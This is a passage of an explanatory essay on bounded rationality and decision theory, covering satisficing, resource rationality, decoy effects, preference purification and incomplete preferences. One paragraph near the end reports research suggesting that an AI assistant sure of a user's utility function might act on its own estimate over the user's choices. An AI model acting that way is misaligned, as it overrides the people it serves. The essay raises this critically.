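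They do not decide between classical logic and its three-valued alternatives. Dewey suggests improving the instructions, for example by showing people which inferences count as valid. Experimenters can also deliberately leave some questions open. In one study, the researchers let people interpret "if" in either of two ways, and marked them wrong only if they criticised others for using one interpretation and then used it themselves. But the researchers still had to choose the rule against hypocrisy. If they had used only norms that participants accepted, they would have needed a further norm for participants whose norms were inconsistent, and another for those who disagreed with that one.

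Dewey's argument largely settles how to score a task, but Dewey did not intend it to settle what rationality requires. Dewey distinguishes solving a task from reasoning well about it, and accepts that someone might fail for good reasons, such as saving effort. An experimenter can also choose the norm arbitrarily. For example, she could tell people to choose the gamble with the highest expected utility, give them all the utilities, and mark every other answer wrong. She would learn whether they can apply the theory, but not whether they ought to use it when nobody has told them to. In the Allais experiments, people were free to choose whatever they preferred, so the instructions did not make any answer wrong.

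### Acting without knowing which theory is right

Someone who cannot decide between causal and evidential decision theory may still have to act. MacAskill has proposed that she weigh the theories by her credence in each, much as Nora weighed moral theories. Suppose Ines faces Newcomb's problem with a credence of 0.9 in causal decision theory and 0.1 in evidential decision theory. If the causal theory is right, taking one box is worse by $1,000. If the evidential theory is right, it is better by $979,000. The expected advantage of taking one box is:

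0.1 × $979,000 − 0.9 × $1,000 = $97,000

So Ines should take one box, though she thinks the theory that recommends it is probably wrong. She would have to be about 99.9% sure of causal decision theory before she took both. But if the open box contained $900,000, the evidential advantage of taking one box would shrink to $80,000 and the causal disadvantage would grow to $900,000, so she should take both.

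The comparison is easier than the one Nora faced, because both theories start from the same utilities and disagree only about which probabilities to use. If Paul has any doubt about causal decision theory, he has a good reason not to press the button, since pressing would be disastrous if the evidential theory were right and only moderately useful if the causal theory were. People who say he shouldn't press may be responding to this difference in stakes, in which case their judgement is weaker evidence against causal decision theory than it seems.

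However, weighing theories by credence is itself a rule for making choices, and Ines may doubt it too. She could instead follow the theory she finds most likely, which would mean taking both boxes. If her credence is 0.6 in the first rule and 0.4 in the second, she needs another rule to combine them, and she may be uncertain about that one as well.

Sometimes the regress is harmless, because every rule she takes seriously recommends the same choice. When the rules disagree, she has to end the regress at one of them. She might say that one rule for handling uncertainty is correct whether or not she believes in it, so she can follow it without weighing it against others. But then causal decision theory might be correct in the same way, in which case she should have taken both boxes from the start.

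## What rationality asks of agents with limited minds

Ines could weigh causal against evidential decision theory because she had two options and a few round numbers. Most decisions are much larger. Suppose a woman wants to plan the next 20 important choices in her life, with five options each time. She has about 95 trillion plans to compare, which would take three years at a million plans a second. With 30 choices, it would take about 30 million years. Vlaev (2018) notes in *Local Choices* that the calculations behind expected utility theory are in general intractable, meaning the work grows too quickly with the size of the problem for any brain to finish.

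When an agent cannot reach an ideal, moving part of the way towards it can make things worse. Suppose a chess program has five minutes for all its moves, and its games usually last about 40 moves. It finishes in time at 7 seconds a move. Its programmer then doubles the time per move, which brings each move closer to the perfect one. The new version runs out of time on its 22nd move and loses games it was winning. An ideal player would find perfect moves instantly, but better moves don't help this program unless it can find them in time.

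Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have proposed several standards of rationality for limited agents. These standards apply to different things, and all but one depend on the agent's environment.

| Account | What it evaluates | Relevant environment |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation to the ideal | A state of belief | None: the comparison is with consistent beliefs |
| Satisficing | A rule for searching through options | The search the person faces |
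| Ecological rationality | A rule of thumb | The kind of setting in which people use the rule |
| Bounded optimality | A whole program on a given machine | A set of environments, each with a probability |
| Resource rationality | A mental strategy, including the cost of using it | The problems a person with a given brain has to solve |

### Getting closer to consistent beliefs

The philosopher Julia Staffel argues that limited thinkers can benefit from approximating the ideal if they do it in the right way. She evaluates a person's credences by how far they are from credences that obey the laws of probability. Suppose Hana has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't, when the two should add up to 1. She would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it stays dry. Only one ticket can pay out, so she would lose 20p whatever the weather.

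If Hana lowers both credences to 0.55, she is still inconsistent, but her certain loss falls to 10p. Her credences also become more accurate. A common measure of error adds up the squared distances between each credence and the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Whether or not it rains, her error falls from 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 to 0.45² + 0.55² = 0.505.

On this measure, moving straight towards the nearest consistent credences is guaranteed to reduce Hana's error, but other ways of reducing her certain loss may increase it. For example, she could also have halved her certain loss by moving to 0.9 for rain and 0.2 for no rain. If it then stayed dry, her error would be 0.9² + 0.8² = 1.45, much higher than before.

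The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry describes similar work by statisticians, who keep perfect consistency as the standard but measure how far someone falls short of it. With such measures, we can say that one imperfect person is more rational than another. But Hana can't learn from them how much time to spend on making her credences consistent, or what to do in the meantime.

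### Rules that suit their environment

Simon's satisficer chooses the first option that is good enough. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) gives the example of someone booking a hotel for a conference. She wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and comes with breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. This saves effort, but she treats a $149 room and a $100 room as equally good, and a lower price can't make up for a room being more than five miles away.

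How well satisficing works depends on the rating she settles for. Suppose she rates rooms from 0 to 100, every rating is equally likely, and looking at another room takes 2 points' worth of effort. If she has found a room rated 80, the next one has a 20% chance of being better, by 10 points on average. The expected gain from another look is therefore 0.2 × 10 = 2 points, which equals the effort it takes. She should keep looking until she finds a room rated at least 80. If each look took 8 points' worth of effort, she should settle for 60.

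In this case, satisficing is the best policy once we count the effort of searching. But she can work out the right standard only if she knows how much rooms vary, and Simon's satisficers often don't know this. They may start with a guess and lower their standards if nothing suitable turns up.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues evaluate rules of thumb by how well they fit the environments in which people use them. They call a good fit "ecological rationality". Bhui, Dorst and colleagues compare two such rules in *The roots of rationality*. With "take-the-best", a person finds the most reliable clue that favours one option, chooses that option and ignores the other clues. With "tallying", she counts the clues favouring each option, giving them all equal weight.

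Suppose she has to guess which of two towns is larger. Town A has a top football team, while town B has a university and an airport. Take-the-best favours A if football is the most reliable clue, and tallying favours B. Suppose the football clue is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, and that their errors are independent. The odds are 9 to 1 for A on the football clue and 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for B on the other two, so A is four times as likely as B to be the larger town. If all three clues were right 70% of the time, the odds would be 7 to 3 in favour of B, so neither rule is better in general.

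Gigerenzer thinks simple rules can improve predictions as well as save effort. Someone who has seen just a few towns and tries to work out an exact weight for every clue may mistake accidents of her sample for real patterns. A simple rule can then predict better, even if she has unlimited time. But simple rules have this advantage over using all the information only in some environments. Bhui and colleagues cite "no free lunch" theorems, mathematical results which imply that no method is best in every possible setting.

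### The best program for a machine

Computer scientists can choose every rule an agent uses, so they can ask which whole set of rules would be best. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent bounded-optimal if it runs the best program available for its machine:

best program = the l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, and E is a set of environments with a probability for each. V is the average value of what happens when the machine runs program l in those environments.

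They contrast this with a chess program that would always find the right move but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs. At least one of them must have the best expected results in tournaments, so some program always meets the standard. That program may still blunder in particular games, because the standard applies to its overall results.

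The best program can change with the environment even if the machine stays the same. Russell and Subramanian use the example of a mail sorter that has to read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose one program takes 5 seconds and scores an average of 0.5 points per letter finished, while another takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. If letters arrive every 8 seconds, the slower program is better. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the slower program finishes only 30% of the time and averages 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 points, while the faster one finishes half the time and averages 0.25.

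Bounded optimality suits designers better than it suits people, who cannot replace the program in their heads. But a person can sometimes change how she approaches a particular kind of problem, and can ask which approach is worth the effort.

### Counting the cost of thinking

The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths developed the theory of resource rationality to answer this question. *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies* (2020) defines the resource rationality of a strategy as its benefit minus its cost. If h is the strategy and E the environment, then:

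RR(h, E) = expected utility of the result of using h in E − expected cost of using h

A strategy is resource-rational if it has the highest RR of all the strategies that the person's brain can carry out.

Suppose Carmen can win £10 by picking the better of two options. If she compares them carefully, she wins 90% of the time but needs 60 seconds. With a rule of thumb, she wins 75% of the time and needs 10 seconds. If each second costs her c pounds, the two strategies are worth:

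Careful comparison: 0.9 × £10 − 60c = £9 − 60c

Rule of thumb: 0.75 × £10 − 10c = £7.50 − 10c

Careful comparison wins her an extra £1.50 on average but takes 50 seconds longer. So the rule of thumb is better when each second costs more than 3p (£1.50 / 50).

| Cost of a second | Careful comparison | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | £8.40 | £7.40 |
| 3p | £7.20 | £7.20 |
| 4p | £6.60 | £7.10 |

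Three pence a second is £108 an hour, so if Carmen would happily work for £15 an hour, she should compare carefully, unless she finds comparing very unpleasant or has something urgent to do. Russell and Subramanian prove a more general version of this result for machines. When every second of running time reduces the value of the result by the same amount, the best program runs the one procedure whose quality is highest after subtracting the value lost while it runs.

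The formula explains how someone can be rational and still lose £10 that she could have won. It also implies that she makes a mistake if she uses the rule of thumb when she would give up little by thinking longer. To find out how often people make this mistake, a researcher has to know how much they would give up by thinking longer.

### How close people come

Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, dealt with this by charging for information. He had 100 people play 20 games online, choosing one of seven gambles each time. Each gamble's payoff depended on which of four colours of ball was drawn from a bin. The players knew how many balls of each colour the bin held, but had to pay a cent to reveal each of the 28 possible payoffs. They had to wait at least 30 seconds in every game, so they had little reason to hurry.

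In half of the games the payoffs ranged from 1 to 25 cents, and in the other half from 1 cent to $9.99. In some games one colour made up at least 85% of the balls, and in others the colours were more evenly mixed. For each kind of game, Lieder used a computer to look for the strategy with the highest expected winnings after paying for information. On average, people's net winnings were 88.8% of what the computer's strategies earned. He concluded that people were at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be. He wrote "at most" because the computer's strategies were only approximately the best.

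One mistake people made was looking at too much information. When the stakes were low and the colours evenly mixed, the computer's strategy was to choose without revealing any payoffs, which earned 13 cents. People paid to reveal 2.7 payoffs on average and ended up with 11 cents.

The figure of 88% overstates how well people chose, because every gamble paid something. In the high-stakes games, a blind choice was worth about $5. When the colours were evenly mixed, people earned $5.78 and the computer's strategy earned $6.42. People therefore got 90% of the computer's total, but only about 55% of what it gained over choosing blindly. Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, ran a larger version with 2,368 people and payoffs that averaged zero, so blind choices earned nothing on average. People scored 57.1% as many points as the computer.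 The games also differed in other ways, but much of the drop probably comes from setting the average payoff to zero.

Lieder's benchmark could also be too demanding. He assumed people could combine the payoffs they had seen without error, and that deciding what to look at next took no effort. If human brains cannot do this, the best strategy available to them earns less than the computer's, and people may come closer to it than 88%. The "at most" therefore depends on these assumptions.

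### Deciding how to decide

The effort of choosing a strategy creates a deeper problem. If each second of Carmen's time is worth 4p, the rule of thumb is worth 50p more to her than careful comparison. But if she needs 20 seconds to work this out, she spends 80p worth of time to gain at most 50p. She would have done better to pick either strategy without thinking, though she could not have known this without some thought.

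Thorstad calls this the regress problem. He imagines someone deciding how much to save for retirement. She has to choose an amount, a way of deliberating about the amount, a way of choosing how to deliberate, and so on without end. If a rational choice at each level depends on a rational choice at the next, it is unclear whether she can make any rational choice.

Some economists extend the levels to infinity and look for the option that is best when every level is taken into account. They then count whatever follows from that option as rational, including the amount she saves. But no one with a limited mind faces a problem that big, and it may not have a sensible solution. In one model, Philippe Mongin found a solution only if the person's way of deliberating led her to the same act whatever the evidence.

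The philosopher Jon Elster suggested that people should stop at some level and satisfice, which means accepting an option that is good enough. Thorstad objects that satisficing also involves decisions, such as where to set the threshold for "good enough" and which options to look at first, and people often deliberate about those. In the hotel example, the woman could work out the best threshold only by doing a calculation, and she would have to decide whether that was worth the trouble.

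Thorstad thinks each level is a separate problem with its own answer. It can be rational to save £2,000 this year whether or not the saver has chosen a good way to deliberate. At very high levels, the rational thing to do is usually nothing, because the effort of thinking about how to think about how to think outweighs any benefit it could bring. He adds that people may not be able to make choices at those levels. At the levels they do reach, they often rely on feelings, such as a sense that an answer came too easily, and such feelings take little effort.

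This shows that every question in an endless series can still have an answer. But Carmen still cannot be sure of finding the answers with little effort. Bhui and colleagues conclude that some part of any decision system must be fixed, and that resource rationality can be approximate at best. Russell and Subramanian's approach fits this conclusion, since a machine can run its program without first computing whether it should. Its designer then has to decide how long to spend looking for a better program.

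### Sensible methods and bad choices

Suppose the woman looking for a hotel rejects an excellent $100 room because it is six miles away, then books a barely adequate one for $149. Satisficing was a sensible way to choose, yet she would probably change her booking if someone pointed this out. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 that it is rational to be irrational when deliberation is more trouble than it is worth. Thorstad wants to explain such cases without this contradiction.

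Many theorists of bounded rationality follow Simon, who called behaviour rational in this sense "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On this view, her booking was rational because she used a rational method. Thorstad objects that this view doesn't allow for mistakes that result from sensible habits. People who say the ball in the bat-and-ball puzzle costs 10 cents often sense that something may be wrong. They take longer and feel less confident than people who get a version without a tempting wrong answer.

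Letting the quick answer stand can still be a good policy. Suppose quick answers are wrong 2% of the time, a mistake costs £5 and checking costs 20p. Checking every answer would then cost 20p to avoid an average loss of 10p. Thorstad thinks that someone who follows this policy and answers 10 cents has decided sensibly not to check but has reasoned badly about the ball's price. We cannot say this if a rational decision not to check always makes the reasoning and the answer rational too. Simon's followers could reply that 10 cents is a false answer but not an irrational one. That reply works better for mistakes nobody could have spotted than for one that takes a few seconds of arithmetic to find.

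Another solution is to lower the standard for acts. Michael Slote holds that an act can be right if it is good enough, even if a better one was available. This makes the hotel booking rational and excuses a shopper who doesn't spend half an hour choosing the best vinegar. But Slote also considers a woman who sells her house for a satisfactory price when she could get more with no extra delay or risk. The shopper can save effort by searching less, but the woman saves nothing by turning down the extra money, which she could give to charity if she didn't want it. Lower standards also fail to explain why people take back their answers once they see their mistakes.

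Thorstad's own solution is to evaluate the method and the act separately and to require the best of each. The effort of searching affects whether satisficing was the best method, but not which room was better. So her booking was not rational, even though her method was. He thinks people are tempted to call the booking rational because they want to give her credit for the method.

Thorstad illustrates why this matters with a mother who has little money and many urgent problems. She sensibly gives most of her attention to food and heating, takes out a loan without thinking enough about repaying it, and loses her home. Someone might believe that society owes housing only to people whose own irrational choices didn't make them homeless. That person would refuse to help her if they judged the loan decision itself, but not if they judged how she divided her attention. Thorstad thinks the way she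 made the decision deserves at least as much weight as the decision itself.

He also argues that the loan must have been irrational because her family can blame her for it. This is doubtful, since they could wish she had not taken the loan and still think that nobody in her position should have noticed the danger. His view explains why she can regret her choice while defending how she made it. But only the verdict on methods can guide someone who has to decide now, because she doesn't yet know which choice is better.

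### Whether almost anything could count as rational

Bhui and colleagues mention a lingering worry that, without clear constraints, researchers could explain any behaviour as optimal in some way. For example, suppose Carmen could also guess immediately, which wins half the time and is therefore worth £5. Careful comparison is best if a second costs her less than 3p, the rule of thumb is best between 3p and 25p, and guessing is best above 25p. A researcher who sees what she does and then picks a cost per second to match can call any of the three rational.

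*Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) reports an experiment with artificial learning systems that had to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. When the researchers tightened or loosened a constraint on the systems, the systems learned different strategies, including some like those people use. This may explain why people simplify in different ways. But if the researchers choose the strength of the constraint after seeing how a particular person behaves, the result is weak evidence that she is making the best use of her mind.

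The theory is much easier to test if the cost must stay the same from one problem to the next. When the prize rises to £100, the rule of thumb is best only if a second costs between 30p and £2.50. If Carmen uses the rule for both prizes, and £100 is worth ten times as much to her as £10, no single cost can make both choices rational. A defender of the theory could reply that she can't carry out the careful comparison, or that switching strategies has its own cost. Asking her to make the comparison would test the first claim. The second would need evidence of what switching costs her in other tasks.

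The choice of environment leaves researchers just as much room to disagree. Answering the bat-and-ball puzzle quickly is a good policy when most problems are ordinary sums, but a bad one on a test full of trick questions. Two researchers can therefore disagree about whether the quick answer is rational, and each can be right about the environment they have in mind. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance which problems count, such as those a person meets in a typical week.

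Lieder's experiment met these conditions better than most, because he set the price of information and the range of games himself. He had calculated by computer that people should look at about 1.8 payoffs when the stakes were low and 10.7 when they were high. They looked at 2.9 and 9.8. The calculation also produced a strategy that researchers had apparently not described before, which is to look only at what each gamble pays for the most common colour and stop at the first payoff that is high enough. Lieder classified 41.5% of people's games as using it, but his definition was loose and would include someone who looked at two payoffs for that colour and then stopped out of boredom. A better test compared how well different models fitted whole sequences of clicks. The resource-rational model fitted 64 of the 100 people best, a model that looks only one click ahead fitted 22, and random clicking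 fitted 14.

In an experiment by Krueger and colleagues, people looked at fewer payoffs than the computer did, perhaps because clicking and reading took effort. To test how much this effort could explain, the researchers gave the computer an extra penalty per click, set so that it would look at as many payoffs as people did. This accounted for only 23% of the gap between people's scores and the computer's. Choosing the wrong strategy accounted for 63%, and more than half of that came from games in which people guessed when they should have looked at something first. A penalty that varied between people, or rose as they got tired, would explain more. But with one fixed penalty, much of what people did still counted as a mistake.

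Outside such experiments, nobody sets a price for each second of thought, and researchers rarely know how much a person wants the prize. If Carmen guesses in the £10 game and the formula describes her correctly, the burden of a second's thinking must be greater than 2.5% of the prize's value to her. She may hate thinking or hardly care about £10, and her guess fits both explanations equally well.

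## Whether evidence can show in what way an imperfect agent is rational

More facts about Carmen could show why she guessed. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, the philosopher Sara Aronowitz describes a harder case. Two researchers agree about every step by which a person reaches her choices but disagree about which part of the process is her preferences, so they also disagree about in what way she is rational. Aronowitz argues that neither decision theory nor facts about the brain would settle the matter, though she hopes something else could.

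### The third dish on the menu

A diner reads a menu with two dishes, Xi'an noodles and eggplant, and slightly prefers the eggplant. Then she notices a third dish, Lanzhou noodles. She has always liked Xi'an noodles better than Lanzhou noodles, so she isn't going to order the new dish. But now the Xi'an noodles appeal to her most, and she orders them.

This seems to violate a principle called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Aronowitz's version, if someone prefers A to B when those are the only two options, she cannot prefer B to A when there are more. Anyone who gives each dish a fixed value and always orders the one with the highest value will satisfy the principle. But the principle applies to preferences, so if the diner can order something other than what she prefers, she may have switched dishes without violating it.

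Psychologists call the Lanzhou noodles a decoy. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments in which Douglas Wedell offered people an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, which are worth about the same on average. Sometimes he added a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble in both respects, and sometimes a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second in both. In about 20% of these pairs of choices, people switched to whichever gamble was better than the decoy. They made the opposite switch less often.

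### Steady preferences seen through noise

Many researchers took such switches as proof that people don't maximise value. Howes and colleagues think a person could switch because she is trying to maximise it. In their model, her preferences are steady, but she knows them only roughly, so a third option can give her some evidence of what she likes.

Suppose the diner has no idea which dish she would enjoy most. The three dishes can then come in six equally likely orders. She knows that she likes Xi'an noodles better than Lanzhou noodles, which leaves three:

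- Xi'an, eggplant, Lanzhou
- Xi'an, Lanzhou, eggplant
- Eggplant, Xi'an, Lanzhou

Xi'an noodles beat eggplant in two of the three, so the comparison with Lanzhou noodles has raised the chance that Xi'an noodles are better than eggplant from 1/2 to 2/3.

The hint can also overcome a slight leaning the other way. Suppose she began 55% confident that she would enjoy eggplant more, which is odds of 11 to 9. The comparison's result is twice as probable if Xi'an noodles are better than eggplant as if they are worse. If we treat it as an independent clue, the odds become 18 to 11 in favour of Xi'an noodles, or about 62%.

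The full model combines a rough estimate of each option's value with a rough comparison of the options' features, such as which gamble has the bigger prize. After Howes and colleagues adjusted three of its settings, it matched Wedell's results with an average error of 1.2 percentage points. When they removed the noise from the estimates of value, the switches disappeared. Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, found that people still switch when the choice has consequences, but not when one option is worth much more than the other. We would expect this if people rely on hints only when their own estimates are too rough to decide.

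The model is less accurate for decoys that people cannot choose, such as a better noodle dish that has sold out. It predicts that these decoys will make people less likely to choose the similar option that remains. One experiment with gambles found this, but in a study of consumer goods, 27 of 262 people consistently behaved this way, while 79 did the opposite. A hint can also mislead, as when a restaurant adds a poor noodle dish just to sell a better one. The diner then learns nothing from comparing the two noodle dishes about whether she would enjoy the eggplant more.

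### Preferences as dispositions

A rival model starts from the Galton box, a board with rows of pegs. Pebbles dropped at the top bounce off the pegs and pile up at the bottom in roughly the shape of a bell curve. Each pebble is in effect a random sample from that curve, though the curve isn't stored anywhere in the box.

Icard, in *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, proposes that many of our credences are tendencies to imagine particular outcomes. Someone who wonders whether a kitchen with a sink also has a stove might imagine a few such rooms and go with the more common answer. Her credence is her tendency to imagine a stove. In a small artificial network that Icard uses as an illustration, this tendency is 56%. With that tendency, she would answer "no" 44% of the time if she imagined one room and 41% if she imagined three. Her answers could therefore vary from day to day even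 if her credences obeyed the laws of probability.

Aronowitz applies this idea to preferences. She keeps every calculation in Howes and colleagues' model and changes only what she calls a preference. In their version, the diner's preferences are a steady ranking that the diner sees through noise. In the version based on Icard, they are the diner's disposition to form different impressions when sampling from that ranking. The diner has the same impressions and orders the same dishes in both versions, but is rational in a different way in each.

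| Question | Steady preferences seen through noise | Preferences as dispositions |
|---|---|---|
| Do her preferences satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives? | Yes | No, or the principle doesn't apply |
| Does she choose as well as her information allows? | Yes | No |
| Do her choices always reflect her preferences? | No | Yes |

The second row needs some explanation. If the diner's preferences are hidden from her, an adviser with the same information could not choose better for her. If they are dispositions, nothing is hidden, and an ideal observer could work out what she would choose after taking endless samples. Aronowitz tentatively suggests that this observer would do better than the diner by the diner's own standards.

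A friend who orders for the diner needs to know which version is right. If she has a steady preference for eggplant, he should order it whatever else is on the menu. If her preference changes with the menu, he has to decide which menu to judge it by. Similarly, someone who wanted adventure at 20 and wants security at 50 may have discovered what he wanted all along, or may now want something new.

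### Why theory, brain data and simplicity do not decide

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour fits many combinations of planner and reward function, but Aronowitz's two versions match in their inner calculations as well as their behaviour. We can't use decision theory to choose between them, because its arguments concern what an agent does, not how its mind works. Hana's inconsistent credences about rain would cost her 20p whether her brain stored two numbers or produced two vague feelings. Aronowitz compares ideal agents to Turing machines and abacus machines, two imaginary kinds of computer that can calculate the same things. Differences between their parts matter only if we care about something besides what they can calculate, such as how long a calculation takes. Resource rationality takes that into account, but it doesn't help here because both diners go through the same steps.

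To prefer the version in which the diner is closer to the ideal, we would have to weigh having consistent preferences against making choices that follow from one's preferences, and there is no obvious way to do that. Aronowitz also points out that researchers disagree about how rational people are, so they can't settle the question by favouring whichever model describes people as more rational.

Brain data looks more promising, but it would still need interpreting. Aronowitz accepts that if neuroscientists found a tidy ranking of dishes stored in the diner's brain, explaining her choices by dispositions would be needlessly complicated. If they found no such ranking, her preferences could still be steady, since a brain might store them in a form that looks nothing like a list. To decide whether a pattern of neurons is a stored preference or only one of the causes of her impressions, neuroscientists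 would need a criterion for what counts as storing a preference, which more brain scans would not provide.

Simplicity helps us choose between explanations when people are very consistent or very erratic. If a diner orders eggplant on 99 evenings out of 100, whatever else is on offer, the simplest explanation is that she prefers eggplant. Supposing that she takes a huge number of samples each evening and nearly always gets the same result would explain nothing more. If another diner's order depends on the lighting, the waiter and the length of the menu, a steady ranking of dishes would hardly affect what she ate, because she would have so little access to it. Most people seem to be somewhere in between, and psychologists disagree about where.

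The argument is strongest when two models make all the same calculations, but in practice rival theories often don't. *Learning What to Want* proposes a test for theories that say people discover their steady preferences as they see more options. If so, the diner should stop switching once she has seen both menus a few times. If the menu shapes what she values, she should go back to eggplant whenever she gets the short menu and switch again whenever she gets the long one. Evidence that the same people can be made to switch repeatedly favours the second prediction. This counts against steady preferences that people learn and remember, but not against Howes and colleagues' model if the noise is new each time.

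Aronowitz thinks researchers need additional standards for imperfect agents, perhaps concerning efficiency, partial consistency or how people learn. For example, we might count something as a person's preference only if she gets closer to acting on it as she gains experience. The steady ranking would often meet this requirement better than a disposition that changes with the menu. But the requirement would be a normative assumption, and Aronowitz does not say which standards to adopt.

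### The rational agent inside the shell

Economists have a version of this problem when they try to measure how well off people are. Behavioural welfare economists often treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that these economists picture each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. In this picture, the shell causes all the errors, and nobody explains why the agent's preferences are consistent.

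In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. It seems irrational for the value to depend on how the experimenters put the question, but the results don't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who goes to a cafeteria and takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, a version of Joe with the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi and every piece of published information. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and how much healthier the fruit is, but may still find that his reasons favour neither. If so, he makes no mistake by following his inclination to take what is at the front, and the cafeteria's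 manager cannot discover Joe's "true" preference by asking what SuperReasoner would do.

Some cases are easier to judge. When energy companies sell the same gas and electricity at different prices, people who pick a more expensive tariff have almost certainly made a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept this because everyone agrees that paying less for the same thing is better. There is no similar agreement about whether to choose cake or fruit.

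One possible defence is that the inner agent is the slow, reflective part of the mind, which psychologists often distinguish from its fast, automatic part. Infante and colleagues answer that the slow part evolved later and seems to help the fast part with difficult problems. It need not be able to form a complete set of preferences by itself. After the philosopher Daniel Hausman replied to their criticism of his work, they conceded in *'On the Econ within'* (2016) that he doesn't fully endorse behavioural welfare economics, but argued that his reply still relied on an inner rational agent.

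The economist Douglas Bernheim, who answered Sugden's criticisms in *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), had already developed, with Antonio Rangel, a method that assumes less. They count one option as better for a person only if she chooses it however the question is put. Suppose one student values the mug at $3.12 when choosing and $7.12 when selling. In both situations she would take the mug over $3 and $10 over the mug, so the method ranks the mug above $3 and below $10. It leaves the mug and $5 unranked, unless there is evidence that she was distracted or confused in one of the situations. Bernheim and Rangel would then discard the choice she made in that situation.

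This method does not need a complete set of hidden preferences, so it avoids the most serious part of the criticism. But it may give no answer in the cases where people most need help. Somebody also still has to decide which features of a situation are irrelevant and what counts as confusion. In *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, Manzini and Mariotti favour working from an explicit model of how people choose. A model of attention, for instance, might show that Joe takes the cake only because he notices it first. But Aronowitz's example of the diner shows that even a complete model may not be enough, because economists would still have to decide which part of it contains the diner's preferences.

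### When incomparable options look like noise

Perhaps Joe judges food by two utility functions, one for enjoyment and one for health, and has no fixed rate of exchange between them, so his preferences are incomplete. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider such a person fully rational, but they prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that if he has to choose anyway, his choices can look noisy to an observer.

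Suppose Joe rates cake 9 for enjoyment and 3 for health, and an apple 5 for enjoyment and 8 for health. Neither is better in both respects. To choose between them, he divides the weight between enjoyment and health and adds up each food's weighted scores. The split varies from one occasion to the next.

| Weight on enjoyment | Cake | Apple | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9 | Cake |
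| 0.4 | 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 | Apple |

If he uses each weight half the time, he takes cake on half his visits. An observer who assumes he has a single utility function will conclude that he is almost indifferent or chooses carelessly. Yet his two utility functions never change, and he never takes anything that is worse in both respects.

Whether this makes him fully rational depends on the standard. He might pay 50p to swap his apple for cake, then change his weighting and pay another 50p to swap back. That would leave him no better off than Ines after she bought back her own bicycle. He could avoid the loss by following Omar's policy on options he has already turned down.

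Benavoli and colleagues focus mainly on AI assistants that learn what people want from forced choices, the usual way developers collect data for training language models. An assistant that is certain it knows Joe's single utility function, and treats his changes of mind as errors, will expect to do better by acting on its own estimate than by letting him decide. Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say that they cannot compare two options.

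Even forced choices contain some clues. Benavoli and colleagues show that when the weight varies slightly around an average, the apparent noise is proportional to the difference between the gap in enjoyment and the gap in health. The gaps between cake and apple are 4 and −5, which differ by 9. Suppose the counter also has a slightly worse slice of cake, which scores 8.8 for enjoyment and 2.9 for health. The gaps between the two slices are 0.2 and 0.1, which differ by only 0.1, so the noise is 90 times smaller and Joe reliably takes the better slice. A careless person with one utility function and the same amount of noise in every choice would often take the worse slice.

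Letting Joe decline to choose would provide more evidence, but he might decline for several reasons. If he is tired or dislikes responsibility, he will probably also decline to choose between the two slices of cake. He might instead have a single utility function but be unable to detect small differences. Suppose he always gives enjoyment a weight of 0.55 and can't notice a difference of less than 1. Cake scores 6.3 and the apple 6.35, so he declines to choose. If the cafeteria finds a better recipe that raises the cake's enjoyment from 9 to 12, its score rises to 7.95, and he should choose it without hesitation.

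If he has two utility functions and no fixed weight between them, the better recipe may not help him. At a weight of 0.7 he would prefer the cake by 9.3 to 5.9, but at 0.4 he would still prefer the apple by 6.8 to 6.6. If he still declines after such a large improvement, that is good evidence that his problem is more than difficulty noticing small differences.

However, the test would not settle Aronowitz's question. One person could still say that Joe has a true weight of 0.55 but perceives it so unclearly that he declines, while another could say that his preference consists only of his varying weights. Joe might reject the first account and say that no weight is the right one. Researchers would then have to decide how much authority to give his view of his own preferences.

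## How one mind can hold several decision models

Joe varied the weight he gave to health, but people may also change their whole procedure for choosing. Suppose a doctor called Farah relies on one telling symptom when her waiting room is full and works through every test result when it is quiet. She wants the right diagnosis both times and has two strategies for reaching it.

Farah may also follow different standards of good reasoning in different roles. On the hospital's budget committee, her colleagues expect her to compare treatments by their cost per year of life gained. At her dying mother's bedside, the same calculation would shock the whole family, including Farah. The committee and the family differ about what counts as a good reason, not only about how to reach a goal.

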